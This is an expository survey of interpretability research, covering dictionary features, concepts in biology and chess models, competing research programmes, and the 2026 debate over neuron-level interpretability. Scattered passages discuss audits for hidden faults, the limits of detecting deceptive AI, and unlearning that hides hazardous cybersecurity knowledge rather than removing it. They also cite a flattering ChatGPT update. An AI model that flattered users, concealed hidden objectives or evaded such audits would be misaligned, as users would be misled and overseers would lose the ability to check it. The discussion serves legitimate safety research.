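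Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, suggests a harder case in *On Optimism for Interpretability*. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT extremely flattering towards users. Before the release, OpenAI's testers had felt that something was off but could not say what had changed. Goodfire argues that debugging tools based on the model's internals might have traced this impression to particular changes in behaviour and their causes. Comparing the features of the old and new models would suit such a problem, because a probe needs a named concept and the testers had none. Nobody tried these tools before the release, so the example is hypothetical.

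The case for a learned basis is even weaker for people who have to act on a single prediction. Orgad and colleagues describe a 2025 system that combined GPT-4 with explicit rules to extract data from clinical records. They say its transparency let radiologists use it confidently while keeping control. The readable part was the rules around the model, much as in Leonelli's proposal for deciding benefit claims.

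### Concepts from a model of single cells

Biologists can measure how active each gene is in a single cell. Neural networks trained on many such measurements compress each cell into an activation vector, which might contain biology that nobody has described yet. In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-Seq Foundation Models*, Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on the activation vectors of immune cells from two of these networks, scGPT and scVI. They used 5,000 features for scGPT's 512-entry vectors and 500 for scVI's 50-entry vectors.

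A list of gene measurements is much harder to interpret than a passage of text, so the researchers wrote a program to find which genes activate a feature. For a cell in which the feature is active, the program finds the most similar cell in which it is inactive, then copies the value of one gene at a time from the second cell into the first. If the feature's activation is 4 and copying one gene reduces it to 1, that gene scores 3. The program ranks genes by their average score over several cells. This tests which genes activate the feature, whereas simply comparing cells with and without the active feature would also pick up genes that only vary along with it.

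An immunologist then judged 20 features and 20 neurons from each network without knowing which were which, and found the features interpretable more often. Some features corresponded to types of cell, such as cytotoxic lymphocytes, and others to processes, such as the release of signalling proteins that attract immune cells. The features also did better in an automatic comparison with known biological pathways. But for nearly half of the features, neither the expert nor the automatic method found an interpretation.

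Claye and colleagues suggest that current biological knowledge may be too limited to explain some of the remaining features. Others could be artefacts of the autoencoder, and the study could not distinguish the two. Repeating the procedure on a second collection of immune cells gave only a partial match, closer for scVI than for scGPT. The stable features are better candidates for laboratory follow-up, although Heap and colleagues had shown that even good labels don't prove that a network learned anything.

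A linear classifier was about as accurate with the features as with the neurons' raw activations, but it was easier to interpret. Its accuracy for cell type was 0.86 with the features and 0.87 with the neurons, and for cell-cycle phase it was 0.49 with the features and 0.48 with the neurons. One feature with a large weight for the phase around cell division represented an active programme of division, while the neurons with large weights had no apparent connection to the task.

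One expert and 80 items are a small basis for judging a method, and the expert could only name features that biologists already knew. Goodfire also recovered known biology when it found that the activations of Evo 2, a model of DNA, reveal a species' place on the tree of life. Such results show that the method can find real structure, but a discovery would require someone to predict something new from a feature and confirm it by experiment.

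### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

Testing is quicker in chess, because a program far stronger than any person can judge whether a move is good. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that people don't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

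AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, Schut and colleagues took the continuation that the search preferred and some that it rejected. They assumed that a concept explained the preference and that a direction v in one of the network's layers represented it. If zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and the rejected continuation, the program finds v by minimising

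‖v‖₁, subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t

The first expression is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, which favours directions that involve few neurons. A usable version must also require a minimum difference, since v = 0 would otherwise meet the condition. Plans that prevent something from happening use the reverse inequality. Schut and colleagues searched only positions on which a weaker and a stronger version of AlphaZero disagreed, to target concepts it had learned late in training.

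This produced many directions, and two filters removed most of them. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions typical of the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. They compared its progress with its progress after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

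The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues used SVD to find one set of directions in AlphaZero's activations on its own games and another in its activations on human games. They kept a concept only if the first set reconstructed it better than the second, whatever number of directions they used. This removed a further 27.1%, so about 17 out of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. The test depends on how AlphaZero represents human games, so a surviving concept may still be familiar to a grandmaster.

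The grandmasters never received a name or a description of a concept. They first tried to solve puzzles that were typical of it, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally tried new ones. The percentages that Schut and colleagues report correspond to 12 puzzles per round for three of the players and 16 for the fourth:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
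| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could drive it away, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen immediately. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened the defence of the opposing king. In one continuation, this allowed White to give up its queen for two lesser pieces and still come out ahead. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson, and in two of the four new ones afterwards.

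All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The study doesn't establish that the concepts caused the improvement, because it had no comparison group. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the players might have learned to expect unusual moves. The second set of puzzles might also have been easier. When Schut and colleagues taught the other network, they used random positions to control for general learning. The equivalent for people would be a group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to positions chosen without concept vectors.

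That comparison would also show whether the directions were needed. The directions grouped positions that supposedly shared an idea, which did not require a complete dictionary. But positions on which a weak and a strong version of AlphaZero disagree might be instructive on their own, and selecting them requires no access to activations.

It is also unclear how far the approach extends beyond chess. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins, who points out that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. A grandmaster can play a good move without being able to explain it, but scientists have to explain their methods to colleagues. The physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't understand, which he calls a "dystopia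 of future science". He thinks other tools, possibly AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

### Ambitious and pragmatic programmes

These modest results added to a dispute about what interpretability researchers should be trying to do. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei argued that people can't stop the progress of AI but can steer it. ZME Science reports that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites Amodei's longer estimate of five to ten years for reliably understanding what happens inside models. The AuditBench results from February 2026 fell far short of the 2027 goal. Even the best tool, which didn't use the model's internals, missed the hidden fault in 42% of runs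 despite the ten guesses.

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that interpretability is not a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, though the post's author once held the opposite view. An auditor who finds no sign of deception in a dictionary needs to know that the dictionary would have contained one if the model were deceptive, and the experiments on missing and unstable features show that this is hard to establish.

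*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, shifted from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI turns out well. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Rob Wiblin writes that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field is "probably dead". The team measures its progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test on today's models and which stand in for the problems they ultimately care about. It recommends starting with simple methods such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when these have failed.

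The objections to this programme concern the proxy tasks. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the change but warns that the more researchers optimise a proxy, the more likely it is to drift from the goal. In *AuditBench*, for example, Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools with a quick test of whether a tool's output contained information about the hidden fault. Some tools did well on such tests but failed to help the agent, because it didn't use them enough, followed false leads or couldn't turn the information into the right hypothesis.

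*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a more basic objection, that when researchers pursue both measured performance and understanding, performance tends to crowd out understanding. Its example is models that describe activations in words. The descriptions may be useful, but nobody can trace which part of the activation produced them. A pragmatist could reply that a tool that finds faults is worth using even if nobody understands how it works. That is reasonable if the tool is used to suggest what to investigate, but not if it is used to certify that a model is safe.

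Orgad and colleagues propose a standard that doesn't depend on choosing between the programmes. They call interpretability research actionable if it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability. They then ask how precisely the researchers specify the action and how well they have tested it. They want interpretability methods compared with ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, not only with each other. They count the chess study as both concrete and validated, which is generous because the study had no comparison group.

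Orgad and colleagues don't demand that all research meet the standard. They discuss a defence of curiosity by David Bau, one of the researchers behind Network Dissection, who argues that nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. An example in their paper supports him. Researchers studying how transformers work found attention components called induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text. According to the paper, this finding directly influenced the design of Mamba, a later type of language model that doesn't rely on attention. A proxy task about safety would have been unlikely to lead researchers to this result.

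Goodfire defends the ambitious programme on other grounds. It argues that interpretability researchers can read every activation of a network and repeat any experiment, while biologists have to rely on imperfect measurements. It also estimates that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers in 2025, so slow progress might reflect a lack of people. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and it admits that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour can be explained, even in principle. Full access to a network doesn't guarantee that a short description of it in human terms exists.

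The dispute is largely about which aim matters most. When people can name the fault or concept they are looking for, simpler methods have usually matched or beaten a learned basis, which favours the pragmatists. But no number of prompts can show that a model has no hidden objective, and the ambitious programme would be hardest to replace for that purpose. Orgad and colleagues describe verifying that dangerous mechanisms are absent as a largely unsolved task, even for models whose weights are public.

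The aims place different demands on a basis:

| Aim | What a basis must deliver | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Find an unknown fault | Coverage of that fault and readable labels | Dictionary features raised detection of one fault from 1 to 8 runs in 16, while tools without activations reached 15 (Sheshadri and colleagues) |
| Rule out a fault | Complete coverage, stability and known causal effects | No demonstration on a large model |
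| Repair a model | Causal effect without damage to other concepts | Tested edits, though surgical repair is not yet fully practical (Orgad and colleagues) |
| Explain one decision | Causal effect and readable labels for the features involved | Swapping "Texas" for "California" features changed the answer to "Sacramento" (Lindsey and colleagues) |
| Discover new biology | Stability, causal effect and labels that lead to experiments | Features more readable than neurons, but no confirmed discovery (Claye and colleagues) |
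| Teach people a new skill | Stable concepts with good examples, but not necessarily labels | Four grandmasters improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52, without a comparison group (Schut and colleagues) |

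## The return to neurons, October and November 2026

Rotations, sparse autoencoders and transcoders are all based on the premise that a network's neurons are too tangled to interpret one at a time. Researchers had argued about this premise since 2013, and in 2026 several rejected it for large language models. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that the neurons in MLP blocks provide as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders do, and presented a method for tracing circuits through those neurons.

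The idea reached a much wider audience on 15 October, when Nick Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word essay. Cammarata was partly criticising his own work. He had written with Olah about polysemantic neurons in 2020 and started OpenAI's project on automated neuron labels. He now thinks researchers can study a network's neurons and circuits directly, without first training a second model to untangle them.

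Cammarata calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis. Neither the essay nor the replies and follow-up studies of the next six weeks went through peer review before publication. Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, sells interpretability products, and had a valuation of $1.25 billion in February according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The most famous polysemantic neuron is the one in Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face and a car seen at an angle have in common. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the neuron responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it.

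It is easy to find something that two kinds of picture share, so the new label needs to predict other cases. Cat faces and car fronts also share a pair of round shapes side by side, the eyes and the headlights. Two other cases favour the V shape over this pair. The corner of a pool table activates the neuron, although it has no such pair. The face of a dobermann doesn't activate it, although it has two eyes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

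On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. This makes the claim more modest. Telling whether the network was shown a cat or a car still requires looking at other neurons.

Another standard example of superposition came from connections between neurons in Inception v1. In 2019 Olah and Cammarata found that a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing "car" in a combination of neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network does so, and he knows of no other published circuit that stores and recovers a feature this way. His correction weakens the historical case for superposition in real networks, but it doesn't affect the toy models of 2022, in which training did produce superposition.

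He also investigated why almost no neuron in the last layer of Inception v1 was easy to interpret. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100% of the new version's last-layer neurons easy to interpret. Bau and colleagues had seen a related effect in 2017, when adding batch normalisation reduced the number of neurons that matched human labels.

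Cammarata then trained versions of the improved network over a 300-fold range of sizes. According to superposition, a network packs unrelated things together when it runs out of neurons, so the smallest versions should have the most confusing neurons. He reports that their neurons were only coarser. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, where a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. This experiment is stronger evidence than the new reading of a single neuron because it tests a prediction of superposition. However, retraining a network with a better design doesn't show that networks already in use are equally clean.

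### Recursive generalization

Cammarata explains most of the remaining polysemanticity by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron develops new meanings that branch off from its original one. One neuron in a language model at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". When he retrained Inception v1 with its original design and followed the least readable neurons he could find, he saw them spread to related meanings.

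A neuron can also seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated things because the researcher has missed the connection between them. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some base64 text and some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the base64 text, he found web addresses containing "pr" words, and when he translated the Bengali, it fitted the same pattern.

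Under superposition, a neuron's second meaning could be anything that rarely occurs together with the first, whereas under recursive generalization it should be related to the first and appear later in training. A researcher could in principle distinguish the two explanations by giving a judge the neuron's original meaning and several candidates for the second, and measuring how often the judge picks the real one. A rate near chance would favour superposition.

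Even if researchers ruled out arbitrary mixtures, they might still need directions other than the neurons' axes. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, treats polysemanticity as an observation and superposition as one possible explanation of it. Neurons can also be polysemantic because a network encodes its features at right angles to each other but not along the neurons' axes, as with "car" and "red" in the two-neuron layer. These features don't overlap, but reading them still requires rotating the axes.

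### What the 90% figure counts

Cammarata's best-known estimate, from a preliminary audit of the open language model Qwen3-32B, is that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. He counted poles because of how recent models compute activations.

In the standard design, called SwiGLU, each MLP neuron has two vectors for reading the residual stream x, a gate vector g and an "up" vector u:

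a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is its output vector, which is the same for every input. Three examples show how the sign arises:

| g · x | u · x | Activation a | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | Strong push along w |
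| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | Strong push against w |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 | Almost none |

A neuron with an open gate can therefore do two opposite things in two kinds of context, and Cammarata judges each of these poles separately. This makes the result look better than counting whole neurons would. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole. Even those neurons may have two unrelated meanings, one for each sign.

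The percentage also depends on several of the auditor's judgments. Auditors must decide how weak an activation to count, because weaker activations include more loosely related things. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. They must also decide whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one meaning. Cammarata himself gives these reasons for treating the number as a rough guide. In small samples that he examined more closely, looking at strong activations, he puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%.

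News reports compared the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that his project at OpenAI had found interpretable in 2023, but thezvi points out that this is not a like-for-like comparison. The earlier figure came from GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and from automated scores. The Hindustan Times gives a better comparison. It reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with newer AI tools and now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have just one main meaning. The model's weights had not changed since 2023, so the increase from 1.7% to 70% comes entirely from better tools and a different standard of judgement.

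### The objections to the essay

Two OpenAI employees called the essay historic, but many interpretability researchers were much less enthusiastic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks that Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of the examples still look polysemantic.

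The chain from "iy" to "do it yourself" shows why the definition matters. Each step is natural, but the first and last patterns have nothing visible in common. Similar steps can connect almost any two things, such as a bank and a trout by way of a river. An auditor who counts such a chain as one job will find few neurons with two jobs. Cammarata answers that the grouping makes sense for the network, and that why things share a neuron matters more than how many one counts. That may be right as an account of learning, but someone who uses the neuron to detect mentions of home repairs will still get false alarms from "iy".

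Nanda's other objection is that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without any guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Labels for single neurons don't describe what their combinations mean, and the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL alone form about 47 billion pairs.

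Cammarata expects the work to get easier as it proceeds, because each neuron researchers understand limits the possible explanations of its neighbours, as in a crossword. He therefore thinks mapping the whole network may be easier than searching it for a vague concept such as deception. The larger hope is that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but he describes that hope as highly speculative.

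*Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, gives two harsher verdicts. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be true, because knowing what a neuron responds to is a small part of knowing how the network computes its answers. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

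*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper, also gives evidence against the neuron basis, though from a much older network. It compares AlexNet's neurons with the principal components of its activations and finds that the neurons give less complete and less interpretable explanations. This is consistent with Bau's rotation experiment, in which AlexNet's neurons were more interpretable than random directions, because principal components are fitted to the data. Cammarata might reply that AlexNet, like the original Inception v1, is an old design that learned badly, but a method for explaining existing networks has to deal with badly trained ones too.

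### Measuring neurons in one model

Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, appeared on 10 November. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, studied the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The MLP blocks in this mixture-of-experts model divide their neurons into groups called experts. For each token, a small component called the router selects a few experts to run, while one shared expert runs on every token.

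Tigges and colleagues first measured how many neurons the model needs for each token. In each layer, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. They kept the 320 with the strongest activations, set the other 92.2% to zero and left the shared expert unchanged. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that neurons exert most of their influence through their most extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

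This result is relevant to a concern from the toy models of superposition, where a neuron could seem to have one meaning when strongly active but several when weakly active. If weak activations hardly matter, their mixed meanings do little harm to an explanation. But an average loss can hide a rare behaviour that depends on weak activations, just as it can hide what a dictionary leaves out.

The researchers then looked for a way to count a neuron's meanings that relied less on a reader's sense of whether the texts that activate it are similar. They traced which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later neurons used it, and grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one whose causal effect far outweighed the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons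 are genuinely polysemantic.

Grouping by connections partly answers Nanda's first objection, because two texts count as having the same meaning only if the model processes them in similar ways. Someone still has to decide how similar the connections must be. A grouping program might also find a few tidy modes for any direction, so the study includes random directions as a baseline. The main figures in its abstract suggest that neurons are fairly readable, but without matching scores for random directions or dictionary features, it is unclear how much more readable neurons are than these alternatives.

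AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Other models used the descriptions in several tests:

- **Detection:** a judge predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation:** a model predicted the neuron's activation token by token. In the range of strong activations, the predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
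- **Synthesis:** a model wrote passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Detection against random text is an easy test. Even the description "American states" would score well for the Colorado neuron, since most random passages mention no state. The simulation test is harder because it measures the effect on the model's predictions. Suppose switching a neuron off raises the loss by 0.10, and the best possible simulation would undo 0.08 of this. A description that scores 73% then undoes about 0.058. This is close to the test Bricken and colleagues had wanted for dictionary features but found too expensive. But it tests one neuron at a time, and errors could accumulate if descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once.

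All of these tests also depend on the texts in which the researchers observe the neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to both of Goodfire's publications, notes that one original purpose of reverse engineering networks was to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen. A description that works on ordinary text may fail in the unusual situation where such behaviour would appear. The synthesis test goes somewhat beyond the original texts, but it only covers inputs that the description suggests.

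### Fewer neurons in proportion, more in total

The sparsity figure came from a single model, so it could not show how sparsity changes with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), posted on 28 November, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning every neuron is available for every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models. For each model, the study allowed loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons were needed to stay within that limit.

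In all four families of dense models, the share of neurons needed fell with size. In Gemma 3, for example, it went from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token grew by a factor of about

36 × 21.5 / 37.9 ≈ 20

The absolute number rose in every family:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
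|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The families cover different ranges of size, so their rates of increase aren't directly comparable. The totals matter more for anyone who hopes to read a model neuron by neuron. Even with perfect labels, a person who spent one second on each of the 286,000 neurons would need 79 hours to read a single token. Explaining one particular answer may take far fewer neurons, because most of the 286,000 may have little to do with it. Arora and colleagues traced circuits for particular answers.

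The study also found that the sparsity of Goodfire's own model depends on which neurons are counted. The model keeps 320 of 4,096 neurons, or 7.8%, but this excludes the shared expert's neurons, which were all still active. With those included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together instead reduces the share needed to stay within the same loss to 12%.

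Some of the apparent cleanness in mixture-of-experts models may come from the router. An expert's neurons look selective partly because they only receive the tokens the router sends them. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method that doesn't use the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the effect may be smaller there. The check also doesn't test the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, which would require labelling neurons.

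### Reading what a neuron writes

Researchers usually label a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it. On 23 November, two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its Fellows programme, proposed looking at the neuron's output as well (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). They used the J-lens to interpret the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream. The J-lens shows which words an activation makes the model more likely to say.

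One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on text about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" to the residual stream, though its inputs alone look like a random mixture of software and religion. An automated description of when the neuron is active omits the name.

Shone and Dunlap used this approach to answer three objections to studying neurons:

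1. **A neuron fires on unrelated inputs.** In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.
2. **The way a network represents a concept changes between layers.** When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them.
3. **Facts are spread over many neurons.** They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to it.

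The 1% figure is narrower in scope than Cammarata's audit. It covers only what a neuron contributes on one occasion, so a neuron that adds one concept in one context and its opposite, or something else, in another could still pass. It also depends on what counts as a concept. A password cracker and an evangelist share only the name "John", which is a single meaning only to someone interested in the next word. A reader who wants to know whether the model is representing hacking would have to look at other neurons. The method also has the same limits as the J-lens, such as having directions only for single tokens.

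The answer to the third objection makes facts easier to read but not easier to remove. If many neurons contribute to a fact, removing it means changing all of them, and some will be needed for other facts.

A second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests whether neurons are useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions and outputs, without labelled examples, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

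Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so Shone and Dunlap could compare each neuron with the same neuron before fine-tuning. They used this comparison to test "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to make a model forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A standard test score would not show the difference, because a model that does not use a fact it still stores scores as badly as one that has lost it.

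### What clean neurons would leave unexplained

If the claims about MLP neurons are correct, a dictionary for an MLP block will have to outperform the neurons, a basis the model already has. The neurons' contributions, each a × w, add up exactly to the block's output, so they leave no reconstruction error and need no error nodes. The neurons of a finished model are also fixed, whereas training a dictionary twice can produce two different lists of features. But neurons are less stable from one model to another. When Bricken and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers, dictionary features had closer counterparts in the second model than neurons did.

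Learned directions might still be useful for summarising neurons. Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of separate contributions for every token, so researchers would need to find groups of neurons that work together. They would then face some of the same problems as with dictionaries, such as deciding how many groups to allow and getting the same ones from a second run.

Clean MLP neurons would not make the residual stream readable. Suppose we rotate every residual vector x with a rotation R, and rotate all the vectors that read from the stream or write to it in the same way. For a neuron's gate vector g,

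(Rg) · (Rx) = g · x

and the same is true of u. Every neuron therefore has exactly the same activation as before, and the model gives the same outputs, provided that its rescaling step treats all coordinates alike. But the coordinates of the residual stream are now completely different. Perfectly clean neurons are compatible with any choice of axes for the stream, so they can't tell us which axes to read.

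A 2023 entry in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a collection of interpretability papers, reports that individual coordinates of the residual stream have some special significance in practice, although the mathematics gives no reason to expect it. The entry tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the updates for each dimension separately. An axis can be special for this reason without representing anything a person could name.

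The output vectors of labelled neurons would explain part of the residual stream's content. At any layer, the residual vector is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier MLP neurons and attention layers. Attention outputs don't come from neurons. An attention head linearly transforms vectors from other tokens and adds them up, without applying an activation function to each entry, so one can rotate the vectors inside the head as freely as those in the residual stream. Labels for MLP neurons also don't explain why a head attends to one word rather than another, the step missing from the attribution graph for "Aunt Sally".

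Concepts that form curves or surfaces are a further difficulty. If seven neurons each responded to one day of the week, all seven labels would be correct, but none would show that the days form a loop. Goodfire's own *the world inside neural networks* describes loops for days of the week and months of the year, and smooth curves for the years of history. The company says that one such curve, in a model of epigenetic data, revealed a previously unknown class of Alzheimer's biomarkers.
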